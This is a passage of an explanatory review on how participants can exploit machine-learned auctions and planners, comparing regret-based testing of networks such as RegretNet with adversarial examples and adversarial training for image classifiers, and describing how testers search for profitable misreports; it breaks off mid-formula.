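# Adversarial robustness of learned mechanisms: how participants exploit rules designed by machine learning, and how to test and guarantee them

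## What a learned mechanism is and why participants misreport

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into outcomes and payments. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. Tax schedules and rules for dividing a common fund are also mechanisms. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules that produce the result the designer wants even though people pursue their own interests. In a learned mechanism, the rules are a model, usually a neural network, instead of being written by hand. The designer fits the model on data or in simulation toward a goal such as revenue, welfare or votes. Anyone who acts under the mechanism is a participant, and participants have their own goals. The adversarial robustness of a learned mechanism is how well it still achieves the designer's goal when participants search the rules for weaknesses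 and exploit them.

Weaknesses exist because the designer has to ask participants for information that only they hold. Suppose a seller invites sealed bids for a painting. Each bidder has a valuation, which is what the painting is worth to them, and nobody else knows it. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder with a valuation of 10 who bids 10 wins and gains nothing. If the best rival bid is 6, a bid just above 6 also wins, and the bidder gains nearly 4. So bidders shade their bids, meaning they bid less than their valuations, by an amount that depends on what they guess others will bid.

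In a second-price auction the highest bidder also wins, but pays the second-highest bid. The bid determines only whether they win, so the same bidder now pays 6 whether they bid 7, 10 or 50. Bidding above 10 changes the result only when a rival has also bid more than 10, and then the bidder pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding below 10 changes the result only when it loses them a painting they could have bought for less than 10. Bidding 10 is therefore never worse than any other bid. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a survey article in PNAS, compares these two auctions with a third rule, which gives the item to the highest bidder at a price fixed in advance. That rule encourages bidders to overstate, rather than understate, what the item is worth to them.

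A misreport is a report that differs from the participant's true valuation or situation. A bidder's utility is the value to them of what they receive, minus what they pay. A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is best for each participant acting alone, whatever the others report. Much of the literature calls this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It does not cover collusion, such as two bidders agreeing beforehand that one of them will bid low. A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful participant never ends up worse off than by staying out. The second-price auction is both strategyproof and individually rational.

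### Why designers turn to learning

A second-price auction already gives bidders no reason to lie about their valuations, so the usual reason to design an auction with a neural network is revenue. The goal is to find the strategyproof and individually rational auction that earns the seller the most on average, given the distribution from which the bidders' valuations come. The economist Roger Myerson solved this problem for a single item in 1981, but the general solution for two bidders and two items is still unknown.

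*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned mechanisms, explains why the second item makes such a difference. With one item, a bidder's private information is a single number. Strategyproofness then requires only that a higher bid never lower the chance of winning and that the winner pay the lowest bid that would still have won. With several items, a bidder can misreport several values at once, such as by overstating one and understating another, and the conditions that rule out every such misreport rarely lead to a formula. The best auction may need a very long list of options, or lotteries in which a bidder buys a chance of getting an item.

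Before neural networks, designers could already use linear programming to get around the missing formula. The designer limits each valuation to a few discrete values and writes the auction as a linear program with one constraint for every possible lie, but the program quickly becomes very large. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, ran one for two bidders and three items with five values per valuation. It had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints and took 69 hours. Because the values were so coarse, bidders could still gain noticeably by lying and were sometimes charged more than their goods were worth to them. The paper's neural network took about nine hours on the same auction and greatly reduced both problems.

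### Auction networks and trained planners

That network, RegretNet, is the standard example of an auction network, the first of two families of learned mechanism. Its two parts, an allocation network and a payment network, both take every bidder's bid for every item as input. For each item, the allocation network computes the probability that each bidder receives it and the probability that nobody does, which always add up to one. The payment network computes a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value they reported for what the allocation network gives them. Since the fraction cannot exceed 1, a truthful bidder never pays more on average than the goods are worth to them, so the auction is individually rational by construction.

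No such device makes truthful bidding best. RegretNet gets there approximately, by measuring how much a lie would pay and penalising it. The measure is regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed:

regretᵢ(v) = max over b of uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

Here vᵢ is bidder i's true valuation, v₋ᵢ denotes the other bidders' reports, and uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) is bidder i's utility from reporting b, measured by the true valuation. Regret is never negative, because the truth is one of the possible reports. If every bidder's average regret over the distribution of valuations is zero, the auction is strategyproof.

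Training then has to raise revenue while it holds regret at zero. Dütting and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a problem with constraints into one without them, by charging a price for each violation:

loss = −(mean revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ Rᵢ)²

Rᵢ is bidder i's mean regret over the training sample, λᵢ is the penalty per unit of that regret, and ρ scales a further penalty that grows with the square of the total regret. To compute Rᵢ, the program must first find profitable misreports. For each set of valuations in a batch and each bidder, it starts from some misreport and takes 25 small steps in whatever direction most increases that bidder's utility. It then holds those misreports fixed and adjusts the network's weights once to lower the loss. After every 100 batches, it raises each λᵢ by ρ times bidder i's remaining regret. Early in training, each unit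 of regret adds little to the loss, so the network gains mostly in revenue. Later the penalty is larger, and training reduces regret. The procedure thus trains the auction against simulated misreports, and Dütting and colleagues remark in a footnote that the inner search has a flavour of adversarial learning.

In five settings with one bidder and two items, where theorists already knew the best auction, the trained networks nearly matched its revenue and allocation rule. With two bidders, two items and valuations uniform between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best strategyproof auction found by an earlier computer search. Mean regret was below 0.001 in all these cases.

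That last number is an estimate. True regret is the gain from the best possible misreport, but a search that climbs in small steps can stop at a local maximum. The search returns estimated regret, the gain from the best misreport found so far, which *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places between zero and the true regret. For the final test, Dütting and colleagues searched much harder than in training, with 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, but even that gives only a lower bound. An and Du warn that weak searches have made auctions look strategyproof when they were not. Dütting and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, low regret on the training sample carries over to new valuations if they come from the same distribution. That theorem applies to true regret, which the search only approximates.

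The second family consists of planners, which are neural networks that set a policy, such as tax rates or the division of a common fund. The designer trains a planner with simulated participants by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error toward a numerical reward. In the AI Economist, where the planner sets taxes, the participants are simulated workers who learn at the same time. In Democratic AI, they are models that imitate how human players contributed and voted in earlier games. Participants often have no valuation to report. They choose how much to work or contribute, and they exploit the mechanism by choosing actions that the designer did not foresee. This makes regret harder to define and search for than in an auction, where a false report is a list of numbers.

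### Revenue that is really regret

RegretNet computes revenue as if every bidder told the truth, both in training and in testing. If bidders can gain a little by lying, the seller will not receive that revenue.

For example, suppose one bidder wants one item, and the bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under the learned rule, the bidder wins and pays 0.5 + 0.1(b − 0.5) if the bid b is at least 0.5, and otherwise loses and pays nothing. If the bidder is truthful, half of all valuations lead to a sale, at prices spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.55. The average price is 0.525, so mean revenue is 0.2625.

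But a bidder who truthfully reports a valuation of 0.8 pays 0.53, and would have paid only 0.50 by reporting 0.5. For any valuation v above 0.5, the best misreport is 0.5, which gains the bidder 0.1(v − 0.5). Below 0.5, no misreport helps. Regret averages 0.0125 over all valuations. Once the bidder learns to bid 0.5 whenever the item is worth at least that much to them, the seller collects 0.5 half the time, for an average revenue of 0.25.

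0.25 is also the most that any strategyproof auction can earn here. With a single bidder and a single item, Myerson's solution is to post a price. A price p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is greatest at p = 0.5. So the trained rule seemed to beat the theoretical optimum by 0.0125, but this surplus was exactly the bidder's regret and lasted only as long as the bidder didn't look for a profitable misreport.

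The same example shows why the penalty weight on regret, λ, has to rise during training. If the slope of the payment rule is adjustable instead of fixed at 0.1, and R is mean regret, then truthful revenue is 0.25 + R and the loss is −0.25 − (1 − λ)R + (ρ/2)R². While λ is below 1, the loss is lowest at some R above zero, so training leaves a little regret in the rule because regret counts as revenue. The flat price of 0.5 becomes the best rule only when λ reaches 1. If the designer stops training before then, the auction's truthful revenue overstates what it would earn when bidders misreport.

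RegretNet shows something similar in practice. For one bidder and two items with valuations uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal strategyproof auction earns 0.550, and the trained network earned 0.554. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remained. But the excess is several times the estimated regret, so the two do not match one for one as they did in the example. The search for profitable lies may have missed some regret, or a lie that gains the bidder very little may cost the seller much more, for instance by moving the bidder from an expensive bundle to a cheaper single item.

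### The open question

Anyone can see the flaw in the example, but nobody can spot one by looking at a network with thousands of weights, and a participant might train a program to search for it. Tacchetti and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. They write that it "may well be possible" to train a participant that significantly disrupts a learned mechanism, such as a planner that learns from human play. They compare the danger to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an image classifier get them wrong. They also worry that people who know a designer will learn from their behaviour may change it to influence the resulting rule. On their account, neither the finished mechanism nor its training is guaranteed to withstand such manipulation.

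They raise all of this as a possibility, and the article reports no experiment in which anyone trained such a participant or steered such a training run. The claim that no guarantee exists is also too broad for some auctions. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* that networks that offer a single bidder a menu (a list of outcomes with prices, from which the bidder receives the one best for their report) are always strategyproof, whereas RegretNet is only approximately so. The question remains open for mechanisms like RegretNet and for planners. In 2026, An and Du still count as open both how to find estimates that cannot understate regret and how to defend training against bidders who manipulate their bids to shape the future mechanism.

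### Learned mechanisms in use

How urgent the question is depends on whether anybody runs such mechanisms with real money. Nobody does so for taxes and redistribution. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and note that the researchers doing it have said their results are not ready for the real world. But learned mechanisms have been used for some years in online advertising, where a platform holds an auction each time a page loads.

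The earlier designs keep most of the auction fixed. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system used at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. A neural network gives each advertisement a score that rises with the bid, the highest scores get the slots, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept the same slot. This is the generalised second-price auction, long the standard for search advertising, with a learned score in place of a simple one. Truthful bidding is the best strategy for advertisers who want as much value as possible and care about price only up to a limit, which is how Liu and colleagues describe Taobao's advertisers. A bidder with ordinary utility (value minus price) may do better by bidding less than their true value to get a worse slot at a much lower price, so the hand-written payment rule does not always make truthful bidding best either.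 In *EGA-V2*, a 2025 design for industrial advertising, replacing the learned payment network with standard second-price payments raised measured regret from 2.7 to 8.2 per cent.

More recently, a network of RegretNet's kind has come into live use. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team that includes staff of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describe it in *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms*. It auctions advertising slots that show a shop and a brand together. They say it is the first of its type in industrial use, and they attribute the delay mainly to lotteries. Earlier networks output probabilities, and if the probabilities for a slot add up to 0.9, no lottery can both match them and fill the slot every time. Advertisers also dislike an auction they cannot follow. The new network assigns every slot outright. In a month-long test on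 40 per cent of traffic, it raised revenue by 1.87 per cent over the platform's previous auction, and the platform then adopted it fully.

These figures come from the company's own team and do not include regret measured on live traffic. On logged bids, the team reports mean regret per bidder of less than 0.130 in auctions with up to twenty bidders and total revenue of about 31. With twenty bidders, total regret could therefore be as high as about 2.6. The network's advantage over a strategyproof mechanism on the same data was only 0.3 to 0.6, so regret could account for all of it, as in the one-bidder example. The live result is stronger evidence because real advertisers choose their own bids, although a month may be too short for them to learn how a new auction behaves.

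Zhang and colleagues considered but rejected an exactly strategyproof design. They argue that finding the best misreport takes an advertiser time and money, so an auction in which misreporting gains little will get nearly truthful bids anyway, and it may earn more. This is a judgement about advertisers, and they do not estimate how much time or money the search would take. Much of the bidding on such platforms is already automatic. At Taobao, advertisers state their budgets and targets and a bidding service works out each bid. *PlatformBid*, a 2026 benchmark for automatic bidding, reports that a learned bidding system now runs across the live-streaming advertisements of the video platform Kuaishou. A program that already places bids in large numbers of auctions could vary them and record what happens, which makes it less safe to assume that finding a profitable misreport takes much time or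 money. However, these services belong to the platforms or work within their rules, and their existence does not show that anyone is searching for profitable misreports.

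## Describing the attacker, and the comparison with adversarial examples in image classifiers

Researchers have been searching for inputs that make image classifiers fail since at least 2013, so their methods are an obvious place to start for anyone testing a learned mechanism. Tacchetti and colleagues compare the two problems in a single sentence. The comparison holds well for the mathematics of the search, but less well for the attacker, because someone who attacks a mechanism has something to gain.

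### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a label, such as "cat". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f output a wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in the permitted range

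They found such a change for every image they tried on the networks they studied, and it was always hard to see. Random changes cause far fewer errors. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after the search made changes about a sixteenth as large. Many of the images altered by the search also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

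Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster attack. The gradient of the classifier's loss L (a number that grows as its output gets worse) shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

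Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the attack succeeds because networks behave almost linearly. The attack shifts a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, by εmn, so tiny changes to the 784 pixels of a digit can add up to a large change in the sum. They then mixed altered images into the training data, an early form of adversarial training, and the network's error on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise instead left the error between 86 and 90 per cent.

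Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. The inner problem is to find the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the permitted set if a step leaves it. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, so they conjectured that no other gradient method would find inputs with much higher loss.

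### The two formulas side by side

The regret formula, max over b of uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ), contains the same inner problem, and RegretNet's training also tackles it by following a gradient. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, call this procedure remarkably similar to adversarial training. The parts match as follows:

| Image classifier | Auction network |
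|---|---|
| Image x | True valuation vᵢ |
| Altered image x + δ | Misreport b |
| Permitted changes S | Every bid the auction accepts |
| Classifier's loss L | Bidder's utility uᵢ |
| Search for the most harmful change | Search for the most profitable misreport |
| Training lowers the loss on altered images | Training raises revenue and penalises regret |

The last row doesn't show one difference between the two settings. In Mądry's formula, training lowers the same loss that the attacker's search raises, and measures it on the altered images. A classifier's accuracy under attack therefore measures how well it works when attackers are active. RegretNet's revenue is calculated on the assumption that bids are truthful, so it doesn't measure how well the auction works when bidders misreport. To get a comparable figure, a tester would have to let the bidders misreport and then add up what they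 pay.

### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The category with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, which people can hardly see. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own strongest attack. The leading classifier in April 2026 had an accuracy of 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on unaltered images, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. That classifier dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leader on RobustBench had an accuracy of 42.66 per cent under attack.

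Making a classifier more robust also makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended classifiers with undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design. The defended classifiers were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For about half of the classifiers, Bunzel had to use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the other two gaps hardly change.

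So vision has no finished defence for mechanism designers to borrow. It does have well-tried attacks, and long experience of evaluations that went wrong.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In image classification, the limit on δ ensures that the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after invisible changes, so any other label is an error. Misreports need no such limit, because a bidder's valuation doesn't depend on their bid. In the earlier one-bidder example, a bidder who values the item at 1 gains most by bidding 0.5. Projected gradient descent still works when the permitted set is the full range of bids, but the starting point matters more. Curry and colleagues start each search at the true valuation, as an image attack would, and can therefore miss a more profitable misreport far from it. Mądry found that restarts reach similar results in small sets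 around images, but a tester can't assume the same for a full range of bids.

Goodfellow's explanation doesn't fit small auctions either, because a bidder for two items reports only two numbers, too few for tiny changes to add up to a large effect. Having so few numbers also makes testing easier. A grid with 101 values per item contains 10,201 possible misreports, and a computer can try them all. With ten items, the same grid has more than 10²⁰ points, so the tester needs a gradient search again.

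The attacker's goal differs too. In Mądry's formula, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the classifier's owner tries to minimize. Suppose a tester gave the higher bidder the corresponding goal of minimizing the seller's revenue in a second-price auction with valuations of 10 and 6. The bidder could cut revenue from 6 to 0 by bidding 0, but would give up a gain of 4. No payment rule can collect money from someone who declines to bid, so there is little point in training against this attacker. The tester can still use the same search by replacing the loss with the bidder's utility. The search then measures the bidder's gain from a misreport, and the tester has to calculate the effect on revenue separately.

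Bidders also respond to one another, whereas an altered image only has to fool one fixed classifier. Regret is calculated with the other bids held fixed. Curry and colleagues argue that this is less of a restriction than it seems, because any false bid a rival might make is also the true valuation of some possible rival. If regret is zero for every combination of valuations, bidding truthfully is therefore best whatever the others do. A small average regret is weaker evidence, because the average can rise when rivals stop bidding truthfully. Suppose a bidder's regret is 0.3 when the rival bids between 0.50 and 0.51, and zero otherwise. If the rival's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the rival is truthful, average regret is 0.003. If the rival learns to bid 0.5 whenever the item is worth at least that much to them, average regret rises to 0.15. A tester can extend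 the gradient search to several bids at once, but no method from image classification predicts where the bids settle when everyone adapts. Adversarial policies, studied in research on game-playing programs, are a closer comparison. They are ways of acting learned by training against a fixed opponent.

The largest difference is that a mechanism's designer can control what an attacker gains. An auction's designer sets the payments, and so decides whether bidders can gain by lying. The second-price rule, for example, removes the motive to lie without making any attack harder to carry out. A classifier's designer can't do this, because someone who wants a stop sign misread gets their reward outside the system. Defences for image classifiers therefore offer no guidance on how to remove an attacker's motive.

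It also means that robustness sacrifices less in an auction than in image classification. In the one-bidder example, the strategyproof rule earned slightly less from truthful bids than the trained rule, but the seller loses little by giving up that revenue, because it depended on the honesty of bidders who would all like to pay less. Bunzel measured a similar-looking loss in classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, but that accuracy is worth having because most photographs come from people with no interest in fooling a classifier.

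### Defences that only hinder the search

One warning from vision applies almost unchanged to learned mechanisms. A defence can stop gradient-based searches from finding harmful inputs even though those inputs still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on this effect, called obfuscated gradients, and the researchers got past six of them completely and the other one partly.

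They chose their method according to what was blocking the gradient. Some defences passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans it up. For these, they ran the full defence but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47 per cent accuracy.

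Approximating the gradient still changes results. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on RobustBench. An attack that used the approximated gradient then lowered its score to 73.10 per cent, and it now ranks second. Bunzel's comparison still lists 75.28 per cent.

An auction can block a gradient search without anyone intending it. Suppose a single bidder wins an item with any bid of at least 0.5 and pays 0.5. Because of a flaw in training, bids between 0.20 and 0.25 also win, at a price of 0.1. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 gains 0.3 by bidding truthfully and 0.7 by bidding 0.22, so their regret is 0.4. But bidding slightly more or less than 0.8 changes neither what they get nor what they pay. The gradient there is zero, so a search that starts at the truthful bid never moves, and estimated regret is zero. With a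 hundred random bids, at least one would fall in the flawed range more than 99 per cent of the time. Networks that assign items outright, like Meituan's, are more exposed to this problem than networks that output probabilities, because a small change in a bid often leaves the allocation unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a blocked gradient, and four of them translate directly to auctions. A tester should be suspicious if:

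- random bids turn up profitable misreports that the gradient search missed
- a search that only submits bids and observes the results beats one that uses the network's gradients
- a single large step finds more regret than many small ones
- a wider range of permitted misreports doesn't increase the regret found

The fifth sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since such an attack should always succeed. Auctions have no equivalent, because bidders in a good auction can't gain by misreporting. A tester could instead run the search on a first-price auction, where the best misreport is easy to calculate, and check that the search finds it.

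Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test for blocked gradients, although some blocked gradients show none of them. For auctions, Curry and colleagues had already cautioned in 2020, citing earlier research on adversarial examples, that gradient searches often miss the best misreport. They therefore use a solver to prove upper bounds on regret rather than rely on the search alone.

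### Attackers with goals of their own

Between the hostile attacker of image research and the bidder of auction theory lies strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose inputs come from people who want a particular decision. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys the field. In the standard model, a decision-maker announces a rule f. Each person knows the rule, and changes their true features x into the features x̂ that maximise

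value of the decision f(x̂) − cost of changing x into x̂

The decision-maker knows these values and costs, and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. Suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs them 1 in cosmetic changes, such as opening more credit accounts. Anyone up to 100 points below the cut-off will therefore raise their score to reach it. If the bank moves the cut-off to 700, it lends to exactly those applicants whose true score is at least 600. These decisions are correct, but applicants with true scores between 600 and 700 have incurred costs for changes that give the bank no useful information.

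People stay close to their true features because larger changes take more effort or money, which restricts them much as the limit on δ restricts an attacker. A bidder can enter a false number without effort or expense, so an auction has to discourage lies through its prices. Podimata also points out that people seldom know the full rule, and that some responses are real improvements. A student who studies more becomes a better applicant, while one who changes schools for a higher class rank does not. The same distinction applies to responses to trained planners. A worker who works more after a tax cut has done what the designer hoped for, but the simulated workers in the AI Economist who moved income from one tax year to another, which Tacchetti and colleagues mention, were gaming the tax.

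Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, bring such motives into image classification. Their attacker may make the same small changes as in ordinary adversarial training, but gains only from certain errors. An online seller, for example, wants a product to look more expensive and never cheaper. The attacker's utility u(y, y′) is 1 if they want an image of class y to get the label y′, and 0 otherwise. The classifier then solves

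min over f of max over u in U of E[ ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ]

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, δᵤ is the change that an attacker with utility u would choose, and U is the set of goals the designer considers possible. If U contains every possible goal, this is adversarial training. If U contains only an attacker who wants nothing, it is ordinary training.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the designer knew only that the attacker wanted to turn animals into vehicles or vehicles into animals. Ehrenberg and colleagues compared three versions of the same network, with these accuracies in per cent:

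| Training | Unaltered images | Attacker with the assumed goal | Attacker who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the assumed goal | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against any error | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Assuming this much about the attacker raised accuracy by 6 points under the expected attack and by 5.3 points on unaltered images, but lowered it by 12.1 points when the assumption was wrong and the attacker wanted any error at all. The gain was smaller when the attacker wanted confusions within a category, such as dog for cat, because adversarial attacks tend to produce those anyway and ordinary adversarial training already defends against them. On road signs, one network trained against confusions within a type of sign was 61.7 per cent accurate against the attacker who wants any error, compared with 53.9 per cent for the version trained against that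 attacker. In theory the second version should do at least as well, so adversarial training doesn't always find the best defence, even against the attacker it trains for.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested more specific assumptions, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label for each class. When the assumption was right, training against it beat adversarial training by at least 6 points on average, whether the attacker was easy or hard to resist. When the assumption was wrong and the real attacker was the worst of the others, this training did worse than adversarial training. They hedged by sometimes training against a random other goal. More hedging reduced the damage, but even constant hedging did not match adversarial training against that worst attacker. Hedging worked better when the real attacker resembled the assumed one, for instance when both wanted the classifier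 to confuse animals and vehicles.

They call these risks reasonable and often manageable. For a mechanism, whether that is true depends on how well the designer knows the participants. Training an auction to have low regret carries the same kind of risk, because regret is calculated on the assumption that bidders want to maximize value minus price. Liu and colleagues describe Taobao's advertisers as wanting as much value as they can get within a price limit, so a misreport that wouldn't help the assumed bidder could help them.

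### What a tester has to write down

A claim that a mechanism is robust means little until the tester has described the attacker. A tester who reports only regret has chosen, perhaps unknowingly, an attacker who wants their own gain, acts alone in a single auction, knows the rule and the rivals' bids, and doesn't try to influence how the designer trains the mechanism.

How much an attacker can gain depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 10, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A bidder who sees the rival's bid can bid just above it and gain 5 on average. A bidder who can't see it does best by bidding 5, which gains 2.5 on average. Regret counts the full 5, so it overstates what the second bidder could gain. Access to the network also matters. In Mądry's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46 per cent against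 attackers with full access to the network and more than 64 per cent against attackers who had to work out their changes on another network. A mechanism that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands less-informed ones, so full knowledge is the safer assumption when the tester is unsure.

The other choices in describing the attacker can change whether a mechanism counts as robust. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value an item at 10, 6 and 2, and the seller holds a second-price auction for one such item each week. If everyone bids truthfully, Ana wins and pays 6.

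| Attacker | What they do | Effect | Does the auction hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, out for her own gain, in one auction | Nothing beats the truth | Seller gets 6 | Yes |
| Ben, who wants to hurt Ana and knows her bid | Bids 9 | Ana pays 9 | For the seller, but not for Ana |
| Ana and Ben together, over three weeks | Take turns bidding low | Seller gets 6 in total instead of 18 | No |
| Ana alone, while the seller learns from bids | Bids 7 in the first week | Seller gets 6 instead of 8 in the second week | No |

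Ben's attack costs him nothing as long as he is right about Ana's bid, but if she bids only 8, he wins and pays 8 for something worth 6 to him.

Ana and Ben's arrangement works without either paying the other. In two of the three weeks, Ben bids low and Ana wins at Cleo's bid of 2. In the third week, Ana bids low and Ben wins at that price. Over the three weeks, Ana gains 16 instead of 12, and Ben gains 4 instead of nothing. In a single auction, Ben would have no reason to help unless Ana paid him. Such arrangements can also arise without an agreement. Tacchetti and colleagues cite simulations in which bidders trained by reinforcement learning came to collude, more often in repeated first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

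In the last row, the seller sets each week's minimum price at 80 per cent of the previous week's highest bid. If Ana truthfully bids 10, the next week's minimum is 8 and she pays 8. If she bids 7, she still wins the first auction at a price of 6, the next minimum is only 5.6, and she pays 6 again. Each auction is strategyproof by itself because the minimum is fixed before anyone bids, but Ana gains by manipulating the data from which the seller learns. People can also plant altered images in a classifier's training data, so Tacchetti and colleagues go a little far when they say this problem has no direct parallel in computer vision. Ana, however, doesn't have to break into anything, because her ordinary bids are the training data.

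## Searching for profitable misreports in a learned auction

To find out whether bidders can profit by lying to an auction network, a tester has to try out lies. When there are too many items to try every bid on a grid, the tester needs a gradient search. It resembles the one inside RegretNet's training, but it runs on the finished network and usually for much longer:

1. Draw a valuation for every bidder and item, and hold these fixed. The literature calls such a set of valuations a profile.
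2. Pick one bidder, let the others bid truthfully, and draw L random bids as starting points.
3. From each starting point, take R steps in the direction that most increases the bidder's utility: b ← b + η∇uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ), where η is the step size. If a step leaves the permitted range, move the bid back into it.
4. Keep the bid with the highest utility, and subtract the utility of bidding truthfully. If nothing beats the truth, record zero.
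5. Repeat this for every bidder and for many profiles, often 10,000, and average the results.

That average is the estimated regret. For each profile, the gain found by the search is only a lower bound on the true regret, because the search may have missed a better misreport. Averaging over profiles adds sampling error, which can raise or lower the estimate.

### A fault that the search misses

Suppose an auction with one bidder and one item accepts bids from 0 to 1. It should sell at 0.5 to anyone who bids at least 0.5, but a training fault makes it charge only 0.2 for bids between 0.70 and 0.75. A bidder who values the item at 0.4 and bids truthfully gets nothing. They would win and pay 0.2 if they bid 0.72, so their regret is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

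As in the earlier example of a blocked gradient, a search that starts outside the faulty window never moves, so the chance of finding the window depends only on the number of starting points. One random start has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that every start misses is about 60 per cent with ten starts (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

Over many profiles, these misses lower the measured average regret. If the valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, true mean regret is 0.18. Bidders with valuations between 0.2 and 0.5 gain their valuation minus 0.2, and those above 0.5 save 0.3 unless their truthful bid already falls in the window. The search would find an average of about 0.009 with one random start per profile, 0.072 with ten, and 0.179 with a hundred. A tester who used only one start and looked only at the average might accept this auction. But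 even that search would find about 375 profitable lies in 10,000 profiles, some of them worth 0.3 to the bidder, so a list of the largest gains would reveal the fault.

If the auction sells a second item under the same kind of rule, with its own faulty window, a bidder who values each item at 0.4 could gain 0.4 by bidding inside both windows. A random start lands in both with probability 0.05², or 1 in 400. The chance that no start lands in both windows is 78 per cent with a hundred starts and 8 per cent with a thousand. With ten items, the chance that a random start lands in every window is about 1 in 10 trillion.

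The tester can avoid this problem by searching one item at a time if each item's price depends only on the bid for that item. But if the low prices apply only when both bids fall in their windows, changing one bid gains nothing, and the odds are again 1 in 400.

### Two attempts to improve on RegretNet

RegretNet's training searches each profile separately for profitable misreports, and its balance between revenue and regret depends on how quickly the penalties for regret rise. In *Auction learning as a two-player game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) tested RegretNet in an auction with five bidders and ten items. It earned 4.768 with penalties tuned for one bidder and two items, and 6.749 with penalties tuned for the larger auction.

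Their own design, ALGnet, replaces the inner search with a second neural network, the misreporter. It takes a profile as input and outputs a misreport for each bidder. Similar profiles usually have similar best misreports, so the misreporter can apply what it learned on one profile to the next. The two networks train in turn. The misreporter takes 100 steps that increase the bidders' utility, and then the auction network takes one step to reduce

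loss = −(√P − √R) + R

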